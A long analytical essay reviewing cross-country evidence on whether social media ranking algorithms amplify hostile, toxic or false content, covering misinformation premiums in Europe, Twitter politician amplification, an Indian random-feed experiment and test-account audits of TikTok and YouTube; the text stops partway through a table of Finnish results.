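Supply partly depends on demand, though, since editors may publish more of what earned engagement before. Researchers would have to follow outlets over time to separate the two, checking whether they change what they post after a successful item.

Talaga and colleagues also suggest that their result eases worries about algorithms favouring negative posts, since favoured posts should get at least as much engagement as others. But favoured posts can get less. If ranking showed negative posts to 20% more people and each person were 30% less likely to react, the posts would get 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the reactions. That is almost exactly the average they found, even though ranking amplifies negative posts in this example. Without the number of viewers, we can't distinguish this case from one in which ranking makes no difference.

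The reaction total also combines likes with "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry", so two countries could have the same ratio while people in one pressed "sad" and people in the other pressed "angry". For most of the period, the angry reaction no longer counted in Facebook's ranking.

### Anger in the United States and excitement in Japan

Most countries in these studies are Western democracies, but a comparison with Japan gives more support to the cultural explanation. In *Social Media Users Produce More Affect That Supports Cultural Values, But Are More Influenced by Affect That Violates Cultural Values* (2021), Hsu, Knutson, Tsai and colleagues analysed about 56,000 tweets by American users and 64,000 by Japanese users. They classified the emotion in each tweet as positive or negative and as intense or calm.

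Americans mostly posted positive content and Japanese users mostly posted calm content, in line with the emotions that people in each country tend to value. But Americans' posts responded more to changes in how much anger and other intense negative emotion other people posted, while Japanese users' posts responded more to changes in excitement and other intense positive emotion. The pattern held after allowing for differences in how much of each emotion users saw, so exposure alone doesn't explain it.

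A recommender that learned from these responses might drift toward anger in one country and excitement in the other, as in markets A and B. The study doesn't establish this, because it measured how people's own posts changed, not which posts they liked or shared. It does show that a category such as "emotional content" can be too broad for testing whether recommenders drift toward the same proxy, since intense emotion was influential in both countries but the emotion was different in each.

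### The misinformation premium in Europe

The most detailed evidence on false content comes from SIMODS, a project by European fact-checkers and university researchers. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers 17 March to 13 April 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in 2026, repeats the work with posts from October 2025. Both cover six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

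The teams searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. For each platform and language, they picked the 50 relevant accounts whose posts had the most views. They added accounts that fact-checkers already knew to be reliable or unreliable. An account from the top 50 counted as low-credibility if it had shared at least two posts with false or misleading information, and as high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy. The teams left politicians and parties out of the main comparison.

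The misinformation premium compares the engagement of the two groups after allowing for audience size:

premium = (interactions per post per 1,000 followers, low-credibility accounts) / (the same figure, high-credibility accounts)

On YouTube in October 2025, low-credibility channels averaged 8.0 interactions (likes, comments and shares combined) per video per 1,000 subscribers, about 11 times the 0.70 for credible channels. But the low-credibility channels were smaller, with a median of 170,000 subscribers compared with 500,000 for credible ones. At these average rates, a video would get 1,360 total interactions on a low-credibility channel of median size and 350 on a credible one, a ratio of about four to one.

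The table gives average interactions per post per 1,000 followers in both waves, with premiums calculated from those averages. The last column compares low-credibility and credible accounts within bands of similar follower counts.

| Platform | Spring 2025, credible / low-credibility | Premium | October 2025, credible / low-credibility | Premium | Range of October premiums across size bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
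| YouTube | 0.67 / 6.6 | 9.9 | 0.70 / 8.0 | 11.4 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| X | 2.6 / 9.9 | 3.8 | 1.26 / 11.9 | 9.4 | 2.8 to 28.5 |
| Facebook | 0.76 / 5.6 | 7.4 | 0.62 / 4.8 | 7.7 | 4.2 to 8.1 |
| Instagram | 9.0 / 45.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 4.6 |
| TikTok | 19.5 / 39.2 | 2.0 | 12.7 / 27.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 29.2 / 25.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 / 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Some of these premiums differ from those in the reports' text. For October, Science Feedback reports premiums of 9 for Facebook and 4 for Instagram, but its averages imply 7.7 and 3.1. Rounding can't explain the Facebook gap, because even dividing the top of the uncertainty range for low-credibility accounts (5.1) by the bottom of the range for credible ones (0.61) gives only 8.4. The report doesn't explain the difference, so 7.7 is the safer figure. An appendix also gives YouTube's premium as 8, but the main text gives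 11, which matches the averages.

The inconsistencies matter most for claims about change. According to Science Feedback, YouTube's premium rose from about 8.5 to 11, partly because interactions for low-credibility channels rose from 5.5 to 8. But the first report's table lists the earlier figure as 6.6, which would make the earlier premium 9.9 and the rise much smaller.

On X the premium more than doubled, mostly because credible accounts' engagement per follower fell by half, while that of low-credibility accounts rose 20%. The two waves used different lists of top accounts, and for technical reasons the second used posts by X's top accounts from January 2026 instead of October. When the researchers followed the same accounts across both periods, they found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups' engagement changed. The rise on X could therefore reflect the different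 set of accounts as well as a change in the platform.

Account size explains part of the premium on some platforms, because low-credibility accounts are usually smaller and small accounts usually get more interactions per follower. Science Feedback describes the results as generally unchanged when it compares accounts of similar size, but YouTube's premium falls from 11 to between 2.4 and 6.6. TikTok's premium remains only in the largest of the four size bands, where credible accounts had been ahead in the spring. On LinkedIn, low-credibility accounts got less than half as much engagement as credible accounts of similar size. Facebook's premium holds up best, at more than 4 in every band.

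The way the teams chose accounts could also inflate the result. A small account reaches a top 50 ranked by views only if its posts do unusually well for its size, while a national broadcaster can reach it with ordinary posts. The accounts that fact-checkers named in advance are mostly free of this problem, and they showed a similar premium in the spring wave, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

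High engagement didn't always bring more followers. On X, low-credibility accounts grew by 1.4% a month and credible ones by 0.4%. On TikTok, credible accounts grew by 4.3% and low-credibility ones by 1.6%. There was no significant difference on the other four platforms.

### Whether country or platform matters more

Neither report gives the premium separately for each country, so we can't tell from the published figures whether it is larger in Poland than in Spain. The premium varies by platform, from about 11 on YouTube to none on LinkedIn.

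Pooling the countries could even create a premium that exists in none of them. In the spring analysis of advertising payments, 65% of the low-credibility Facebook accounts were Polish or Slovak, compared with 41% of the credible ones. If every Polish and Slovak account got 4 interactions per 1,000 followers and every French and Spanish account got 1, regardless of credibility, the low-credibility group would average 2.9 and the credible group 2.2, with each account counting equally. That would be a false premium of 1.3 times, far below the 7 times found on Facebook, so the mix of countries can't account for most of the Facebook premium. But the pooled result could still come from a large premium in two countries and a small one in the other two.

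The reports give country figures for prevalence, the share of widely viewed posts on the chosen topics that contain false or misleading claims. Fact-checkers in each country judged 500 posts per platform. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000.

In October 2025, about 39% of the TikTok posts in France were false or misleading, compared with about 17% in Spain and between 8% and 12% in Poland. The rates on Facebook and X in France were about 21%. In Slovakia, the rates on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube ranged from 17% to 25%, and those on the other three platforms were well below that. In Poland, the rates on the four platforms other than LinkedIn and X were too close to tell apart. The spring results for France and Poland were similar to October's, but in Spain the spring rate was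 near 5% on every platform except LinkedIn.

Prevalence varies about as much by country as by platform. Across the four countries combined, rates ranged from 8% on Instagram to 25% on TikTok, excluding LinkedIn at 1%. TikTok's rate alone differed by a similar factor, about threefold, between Poland and France, so its overall figure of 25% would be misleading for Poland. The choice of platform also makes a large difference in France but little difference in Poland.

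Part of the country difference may come from the measurement. Each national team judged its own posts, and no one rated the same posts across all four countries, so a stricter French team would produce a higher French rate. The keywords for national politics also differed by country. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the spring data and found that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts. But these measurement differences don't easily explain why the French team found about 40% on TikTok and about 20% on Facebook, while the Polish team found almost no difference between the two platforms.

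False posts in different countries shared some subjects. Health accounted for 43% of false posts in both waves, and the most common theme in October was that diet, natural or folk remedies can cure major diseases. But Science Feedback found no dominant theme in national politics because the claims differed so much between countries. Earlier research that Amarasinghe and colleagues cite found that about a third of repeated false claims appear in more than one language, although most repetition stays within one language.

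### Why the results conflict

A post can be hostile, negative or false without being the other two. The claim that lemon detoxifies the body, which appeared in the SIMODS data, is false but cheerful, and it attacks no one. A report that an airstrike has killed a pregnant woman is negative but may be accurate. An insult to an opposing politician is hostile but may contain no factual claim. A feed could rank the first post high and the other two low, and all the results above would still hold.

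Which platform has more problematic content depends on what is counted. In October 2025, Facebook had more false content than X, at 15% against 11%. When the researchers also counted abusive posts and posts that support a misleading story without stating anything false, the figures were 34% and 32%, too close to show which platform had more.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Talaga and colleagues compared news organisations' negative posts with other posts from news organisations. The misinformation premium compares low-credibility accounts with reputable news outlets and scientific institutions. It counts every post by a low-credibility account, including accurate ones, so it might reflect a personal or partisan style that such accounts happen to share.

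The accounts that fit neither group, many of which mainly post opinion, support this suspicion. In October 2025 they got more interactions per follower than low-credibility accounts on X (18.1 against 11.9), TikTok (38.2 against 27.0), Instagram and LinkedIn. On those platforms, opinion may attract engagement whether or not it comes with false claims. But on Facebook and YouTube, low-credibility accounts got roughly three times as many interactions per follower as the accounts that fit neither group, so falsehood or something closely associated with it seems to bring an extra advantage there.

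In the spring wave, Facebook accounts of politicians and parties got 26 interactions per 1,000 followers if they repeatedly shared false claims and 38 if they did not. Both figures were far above the 5.6 for ordinary low-credibility accounts. On X, however, the political accounts that repeatedly shared false claims did better than those that did not.

Finally, engagement per post is not amplification. A post can collect more interactions because more people see it or because the people who see it are more likely to respond. Views were available for three platforms, which makes a rough separation possible:

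interaction premium ≈ (ratio of views per follower) × (ratio of interactions per view)

In October, low-credibility accounts on X got about five times as many views per follower as credible ones and about twice as many interactions per view. YouTube's figures were similar. On TikTok, low-credibility accounts got twice as many views per follower, but their viewers were no more likely to interact. In the spring, low-credibility accounts on X had only about twice as many views per follower as credible ones, but already had about twice as many interactions per view. The premium on X therefore grew because the gap in views per follower widened.

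The gap in reach still doesn't measure the effect of ranking. Views also come from searches, links on other sites and reshares, and some of those views would occur with a chronological feed too. Follower counts are a poor guide to a post's expected audience on apps that mainly recommend accounts people don't follow. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need a baseline feed and usually an experiment.

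## Separating the ranking system from its audience by experiment

A hostile feed can result from the ranking, from the posts available or from the accounts people choose to follow. Experiments can separate these causes by giving similar people different feeds. Suppose hostile posts make up 15% of the average ranked feed in one country and 6% in another, while the chronological feeds contain 10% and 4%. Ranking raises the hostile share by half in both countries, and the rest of the difference between them is already present in the chronological feeds. Comparing only the ranked feeds would make the first country's ranking look much worse.

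Amplification expresses this comparison as a single number:

amplification = (reach under ranking / reach in the baseline feed) − 1

Reach is the proportion of users who see at least one post from a given set, such as all posts by one party's politicians. If 30% of people with a ranked feed see such a post, and 20% of people with a chronological feed do, amplification is 30/20 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. A negative figure means ranking reduces reach. The formula also works with shares of posts, as in the hostile feeds above, but can then give a different answer.

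Reach can't exceed 100%, so the maximum amplification depends on the baseline. A party that reaches 60% of users in a chronological feed can gain at most 67%, while one that reaches 5% can gain up to 1,900%. Politicians with small followings can therefore show more amplification in one country than well-known politicians do in another, even if the ranking system treats them alike.

The result also depends on the baseline. A chronological feed usually leaves out posts by strangers, so comparing a ranked feed with it also measures the effect of adding those posts. A random feed ignores whom the user follows, so it is closer to the inventory.

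### Politicians on Twitter in seven countries

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological one. By 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), by researchers from Twitter and several universities, compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. The study tracked 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States from April to mid-August 2020. It counted a politician as reaching a user if at least half of one of the politician's tweets stayed on the user's screen for half a second, and it included only users in the politician's own country.

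All the major parties gained from ranking, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%.

The effect had the same direction across countries but varied in size. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so it increased the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by 87%. The same calculation for the British parties gives 30%.

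Germany was the exception, with no significant difference between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. It was the only one of the seven countries where the two parties compared were governing together, which may have made their tweets and audiences more alike. The result doesn't establish that ranking worked differently in Germany, because a gap that is not significant there can still be compatible with the gaps found elsewhere.

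Ranking did not generally favour the political extremes. Parties such as Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally in France gained less from it than moderate parties in the same country. Ranking also did not consistently favour either governing or opposition parties.

When Huszár and colleagues measured amplification for individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification in the comparisons they ran. The party and individual results can differ because politicians in the same party share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 of 100 users chronologically and 20 under ranking. Each politician's amplification is 100%. If the first party's politicians always reach different people, the party goes from 20 users to 40, also 100%. If the second party's politicians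 reach the same 10 people chronologically but different people under ranking, the party goes from 10 users to 40, or 300%. So the right's advantage could partly come from how its politicians' followers overlap, and need not mean the system scored a typical conservative's tweets higher.

This is still the best direct comparison between countries, because the platform, period, baseline and measure were the same in all seven. Its weakness as evidence of drift is that it studied politics, and more reach for a conservative legislator isn't a movement toward low-value content. The team had planned to study abuse and misinformation as well, but gave priority to politics because better outside data existed.

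The choice of countries also depended on the available data. India, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia had enough Twitter users for the analysis, but the team couldn't find reliable lists of their legislators' accounts. The result therefore covers seven rich democracies and leaves out several of the markets where a different pattern would be most informative.

The true effects were probably larger than the measured ones, because people with chronological timelines still saw tweets that others had found through ranked timelines and retweeted. This made the two groups more alike.

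### Twitter and X after the 2022 sale

The seven-country comparison predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, so it describes the system under its previous owners. Two later experiments used the same kind of baseline, but only in the United States.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American users. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets each user would have seen in each feed, then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet. Users judged that 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed hostility toward an out-group, compared with 38% in the chronological feed, a relative increase of 21%. They judged that 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological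 feed, a relative increase of 19%.

For each tweet, the users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This comes close to measuring drift directly, because the same people whose feeds showed what ranking selected also judged its value. It also suggests that, for these users, the problem was mainly in political content.

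In their 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 20% and of liberal posts by 3%. The American result from 2020 was in the same direction, although that study counted the people legislators reached, while the 2023 experiment counted posts by anyone.

The feed's mix of news and entertainment changed more than its political content. The share of posts from news organisations fell by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose by 9.1 points. Political content as a whole rose by only 3.9 points, so a study that coded posts only for ideology would have missed most of the effect.

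Amplification also depends on the user's politics. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts on X before the 2024 US election and found that left- and right-leaning accounts each saw more of the prominent users who shared their leaning. Among the users whom the system amplified, the increase averaged 37% for left-leaning accounts and 30% for right-leaning ones. The baseline was the timelines of politically balanced test accounts rather than a chronological feed, so these figures describe how the system adapts to a user's politics and can't be compared with those of Huszár and colleagues.

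### A random feed in India

The largest experiment outside the West measured toxic content directly. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian short-video and image platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. In February 2023 the platform gave two million randomly chosen users a random feed as a baseline and kept six million others on the usual personalised one.

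The main results cover 231,814 active users of the Hindi version over the first month. Kalra extracted the text from posts and scored it with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Posts scoring above 0.2 out of 1 counted as toxic. Kalra was mainly concerned with attacks on India's Muslim minority, but the measure also picks up other abuse, such as sexist and homophobic posts.

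The random feed reduced the number of toxic posts a user saw by 27%. Exposure depends on how much people view and on what they are shown:

exposure = posts viewed × toxic share

| Average per user in one month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic share of posts viewed | 7.42% | 6.78% | −9% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |

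Multiplying the average number of posts viewed by the average toxic share gives 246.7 × 0.0742 = 18.3 toxic posts for the personalised feed and 211.2 × 0.0678 = 14.3 for the random one, a fall of 22%. The measured fall is larger because users who had been seeing the most toxic content cut their viewing the most, which the separate averages don't capture.

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the 27% fall mainly to this reduced use. On average, reduced viewing did account for more of the fall than the change in the feed's content. But the reverse was true for the fifth of users with the highest toxic share before the experiment. They viewed 23% fewer posts and 49% fewer toxic ones, so the toxic share of what they viewed must have fallen by roughly a third (0.51 / 0.77 = 0.66).

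The fifth of users with the lowest previous exposure saw about 13 toxic posts with the random feed and 10 with the personalised one. Personalisation therefore lowered the number of toxic posts by about 23% for this group, while raising it by about 96% for the most exposed fifth, who were drawn to such posts. Across all users, it raised the number by 36% (18.8 / 13.8 − 1).

A country's average amplification therefore depends on its mix of users. Even if two countries had the same algorithm, and people with the same tastes got the same feeds in both, the average would be higher in the country where more people seek out toxic posts.

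Users given the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer. The average ratio of toxic shares to toxic views rose 18%, from 0.040 to 0.047, and the increase came mainly from users with the most previous exposure. Dividing total toxic shares by total toxic views gives a smaller rise of about 10%. Kalra interprets the increase as evidence that people seek out what they already like. That is plausible, but the random feed also changed which toxic posts people saw, and some of those posts may have been easier to share.

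In a later survey, users with a strong previous interest in toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, although the result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The random feed was also not fully random, because posts that appealed to the average user could still rank highly. The platform normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and matches it to a similar list for each post. For the experiment, it replaced each user's list with one drawn at random from around the average user's. This removed the influence of personal taste more thoroughly than that of popular taste. If most users in a country were drawn to hostile posts, a baseline like this one would therefore contain many of them.

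Personalisation also affected how much non-political content users saw. Good-morning greetings and devotional posts are among the most popular material on the platform, and politics is the least popular genre. With the random feed, users saw more posts about Hindu deities and about the same number of greetings. So personalisation had been moving people away from some widely liked religious content as well as toward toxic posts. That doesn't establish drift, because Kalra did not ask users which posts they valued.

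### Testing the audience and the ranking separately

People in Kalra's experiment may have left because they missed toxic posts or because a random feed is dull. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation separately in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 users, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension secretly hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of these users.

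The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the remaining content was on average 73% less toxic. An index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, and users saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 22% more time on related sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. The platforms' algorithms didn't react, so the experiment measured how the audience responds when toxic posts disappear but the ranking stays the same.

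In a second, more direct experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. Yet they seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, while profanity made no clear difference. A recommender that counted those clicks as approval would rate the hateful post too highly.

The Indian and American results both show that less toxic content can go together with less use and more time elsewhere. They measure different responses, because one experiment replaced the whole feed and the other removed a small part of it.

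Researchers have also built their own ranking systems. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply feeds. *Nature* published the study in May 2026. Over eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 American users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users.

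The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The country, platform and ranking method stayed the same. If the effect can double in a few weeks in one country, a similar gap between studies done in two countries at different times is weak evidence that their cultures differ.

The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to an audience with a different political balance, even in the United States.

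In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the platforms' existing feeds. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, and 9,386 American users took part. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, some replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one added reliable news.

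Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility toward the other party slightly, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of the gap between users' feelings for their own party and for the other. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall. The same set of changes had opposite effects on time spent within a single country, so a company that tested such a ranking on X in one country and on Facebook in another could easily mistake a difference between platforms for a difference between national audiences.

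This trial compares an alternative feed with the default, which may already have been holding back some harmful posts. It had no feed without engagement ranking, so it doesn't measure amplification.

### Which results can be compared

Some of these studies report a fall when ranking stops and others report a rise when it starts, so the table shows each result as the ranked feed relative to its baseline. It leaves out the hiding study and the trial of five rankings, which had no such baseline.

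| Experiment | Place and platform | Baseline | Measure | Ranked feed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Seven countries, Twitter, 2020 | Chronological | Users reached by a party's legislators | Canada: right +167%, left +43%; UK: right +176%, left +112% |
| Milli and colleagues | United States, Twitter, 2023 | Chronological | Share of political tweets hostile to an out-group | +21% |
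| Gauthier and colleagues | United States, X, 2023 | Chronological | Share of posts that are conservative or liberal | Conservative +20%, liberal +3% |
| Kalra | India, short-video platform, 2023 | Random | Number of toxic posts viewed; toxic share of posts | Number +36%, share +9% |
| Northwestern University | United States, Bluesky, 2024 | Chronological | Moral outrage and political content | +37% before the election, nearly +80% after |

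The Indian 36% and the American 37% match only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The Indian figure counts toxic posts and includes the effect of people viewing more when the feed is personalised. As a share of the feed, toxic content rose by only 9%. The American figure, from Bluesky, covers outrage and political language, which need not be toxic, and its baseline already reflected whom people followed.

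The 9% share in India can't be compared with the 21% share on Twitter either, because American readers judged hostility in political tweets, while a classifier scored Hindi posts of every kind for toxicity. Kalra's threshold was also a compromise. When two Hindi readers labelled a sample of posts, the classifier's F1 score against their labels was only 0.39. F1 accounts for both missed toxic posts and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Errors of that size could hide a real difference between two countries or create a false one.

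Only the seven-country Twitter study can be used to compare effect sizes across countries. The other experiments support only the weaker conclusion that engagement ranking increased some kind of hostile or toxic content in both the United States and India. In India it did so on average, but not for users who had shown little interest in such content. Because each experiment had a baseline, these results make a common human response more plausible than engagement counts alone could. But two countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and neither experiment tested whether different content, such as devotional posts or celebrity gossip, would gain more in other countries.

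### The missing experiment

A better test would run one design in several countries at once. Researchers could build their own recommender, as the Bluesky team did, and use the same weights everywhere while training its predictions on each country's users. In each country, they would randomly assign people to this feed, a chronological feed or a random draw from the same inventory. The test should include countries that previous work left out, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. It should also either avoid national elections or cover one in every country.

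Part of the experiment would use matched pools of posts to separate audiences' tastes from the mix of posts available. In each country, 20% of the posts might be hostile, 20% greetings, 20% celebrity news and so on, all written locally. Similar gains for hostile posts everywhere would favour a common response, while gains for different kinds of post in different countries would favour a cultural explanation. If the matched pools give similar results across countries but the ordinary feeds don't, the difference lies in what creators supply or in how much of it safeguards suppress. The researchers would need to log each post's score before and after any demotion to tell those two apart.

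Local coders would have to label the posts, because an outsider or a classifier trained mainly on English can miss an insult that depends on caste, dialect or a recent scandal. But national teams may differ in strictness, as in the European study of false posts, so every team should also label a shared set of translated posts. Huszár and colleagues had a similar problem with American news. Under one set of media ratings, the partisan right was amplified slightly more than the partisan left, while under another the main finding was that the partisan left was amplified unusually little.

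To detect drift, the researchers would also have to ask users about the value of individual posts, as Milli and colleagues did.

To detect a difference between two countries that is half as large as the effect of ranking itself, such a study would need about eight times as many participants in each country as a one-country test of that effect. Milli and colleagues tested 806 people, so a study with their design would need about 6,400 per country for the same statistical power.

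Browser extensions also make it hard to compare countries. The American trials on Facebook, Reddit and X used extensions for desktop computers, but most Indians use social media on their phones. An extension would reach an unusual minority of Indian users and a much larger share of the American public, so the two samples would differ from the start. Kalra avoided this problem because the platform changed the feed itself. To do the same in several countries, researchers would need a company willing to cooperate in all of them, or an open network with enough ordinary users in each.

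## Running the same account test in several countries

Researchers can compare recommenders without a company's help by opening accounts in several countries, making them all behave the same way and recording what each one is shown. Facebook's own staff have also used this method, called a test-account audit. Because the accounts behave alike, any difference between countries must come from the ranking, the inventory or the safeguards. Real users still have some influence, because the ranking model learned from what people in each country did.

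The accounts also follow an invented script, so an audit shows how a feed responds to that script, and real people may never behave that way.

### Setting up a fair comparison

To test whether an app shows more depressive videos to teenagers who linger on them, researchers can create accounts in each country with the same age and settings, choose the local language and connect through a local network address. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) compared YouTube searches in the United States and South Africa. They first tried giving the browser false coordinates, but YouTube took the location from the network address, so they had to rent addresses in each city.

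Each account then follows a script. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) studied what YouTube shows children in Kyrgyzstan. Their simulated users watched ten videos for about five minutes each, then clicked through eight more steps while a program recorded the recommendations. The team used each simulated user only once so that no history carried over. In a test across several countries, the opening videos also need to be comparable. A translated video might be famous in one country and obscure in another, so it is safer for local researchers to pick videos by a common rule, such as the top results for equivalent searches.

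A control account behaves the same way but shows no interest in the subject. A stricter test adds accounts that show just as much interest in something harmless, such as cooking. If cooking videos increase as much as depressive ones, the system responds to interests in general and has no special tendency to promote depressive content.

Researchers also need repeated runs, because two identical accounts rarely see identical feeds. Jung and colleagues ran twin bots in every city at the same moment and treated any difference between twins as noise. They used three cities per country. The bots in Houston got more misinformation than those in Los Angeles, so a test with only one American city could have produced a different national comparison depending on the city.

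Finally, people who know the country have to label the results. Student assistants in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos that Escher and colleagues collected. Two people judged each video, and a third settled disagreements. No public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and titles were unreliable because YouTube had automatically translated some English ones into Russian.

Even a well-run test can support opposite verdicts. In this invented example, the same script raises the share of depressive videos in two countries:

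| Country | Control accounts | Interested accounts | Ratio | Rise | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 40% | 4 | 30 points | 6.0 |
| E | 5% | 20% | 4 | 15 points | 4.75 |

The two systems respond identically when the effect is measured as a ratio, but the effect in D is twice as large when measured in percentage points. The odds ratio, which compares depressive videos with all other videos in each feed, is larger in D, but less than twice as large. The ratio also differs between the systems if researchers apply it to the rest of the feed, which shrinks by a third in D (from 90% to 60%) but by only 16% in E (from 95% to 80%).

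The right scale depends on the question. Someone worried about harm should use percentage points, because an interested teenager in D sees 30 extra depressive videos per hundred and one in E sees 15. Someone asking whether the recommender multiplies an interest equally in both places might prefer the ratio, although a high control share limits how large it can be. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and publish all four shares, so readers can check the results on other scales.

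### Scripts that fill the feed by themselves

The human rights group Amnesty International tested TikTok's main feed with accounts in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States in research published in 2023. It followed up in France with *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). Dittmer (2026), summarising the results for Amnesty in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings and points to its content rules and user controls, but the European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion in November 2026.

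These tests show that the feed can change this quickly. They are weaker evidence about how the feed treats a typical teenager or whether it behaves the same way in each country, because the result depends heavily on the script.

Suppose, as a simple model, that a recommender fills each batch of videos in proportion to the time the user spent on each subject in the previous batch. This rule does not favour sad videos. At the start, 10% of the videos are sad, and the script watches those for 60 seconds and everything else for 5. Sad videos then take up 6 of every 10.5 seconds of viewing, so they make up 57% of the next batch and 94% of the one after. For a teenager who watches sad videos for 15 seconds and others for 10, the share would rise from 10% to 14% and then 20%.

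A strong script can also hide differences between countries. If the starting share is 5% instead of 10%, the same script raises it to 39% and then 88%. One feed started with twice the share of the other, but they ended up almost alike because the script pushed both close to the maximum. Finding feeds full of depressive videos in several countries is therefore poor evidence that the countries are alike. A better test would vary how long the accounts linger and compare how much lingering it takes to change the feed in each country.

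The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has repeated the same YouTube test over time. In the British test, according to Citi Newsroom, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, viewed 10 potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image, and then assessed the next 100 recommendations. One in ten was harmful eating-disorder content in 2026, down from one in four in 2024. Tests with American and EU profiles gave similar results. Gutelle (2026), in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do*, gives different figures for the fall, from one in three to one in nine.

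The improvement is probably real, but the test is too small to rank countries. The earlier EU test, reported in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025), also used 100 recommendations, made to the account of a fictional girl in Ireland. With a sample that size, a true rate from about 5% to 17% could plausibly produce an observed 10%. To distinguish a country with a 10% rate from one with a 15% rate, researchers would need nearly 700 recommendations in each, and more if videos recommended to the same account tend to be similar.

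The fall may reflect a change in YouTube's safeguards. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) notes that the group was checking for improvement as Britain and the EU enforced new online safety laws. The similar result in the United States, which neither law covers, would fit a worldwide change.

The results also depend on the definition of harm. In the 2024 test, about a third of the recommendations were harmful eating-disorder videos. Using a broader definition, the group found that almost 70% were likely to create or worsen anxieties about the body, CBS News reported.

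### Political feeds in Finland, France and Romania

Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms and Democracy*, report a larger test for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran two accounts aged 18 to 24 on each of Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania. It later repeated the test in Finland with six more accounts, for a total of 24. Over seven sessions, each account first showed no particular interest in politics, then followed parties across the spectrum, and finally showed interest in only one side. In Romania the two sides were supporters and critics of the EU, because that division is clearer there than the one between left and right.

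The headline result is that 58% of the posts with a clear political leaning were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. The countries differed widely:

| Test | Right-wing | Left-wing | Centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, summer 2025 | 308 (75%) | 86 (21%) | 14 (3%) |
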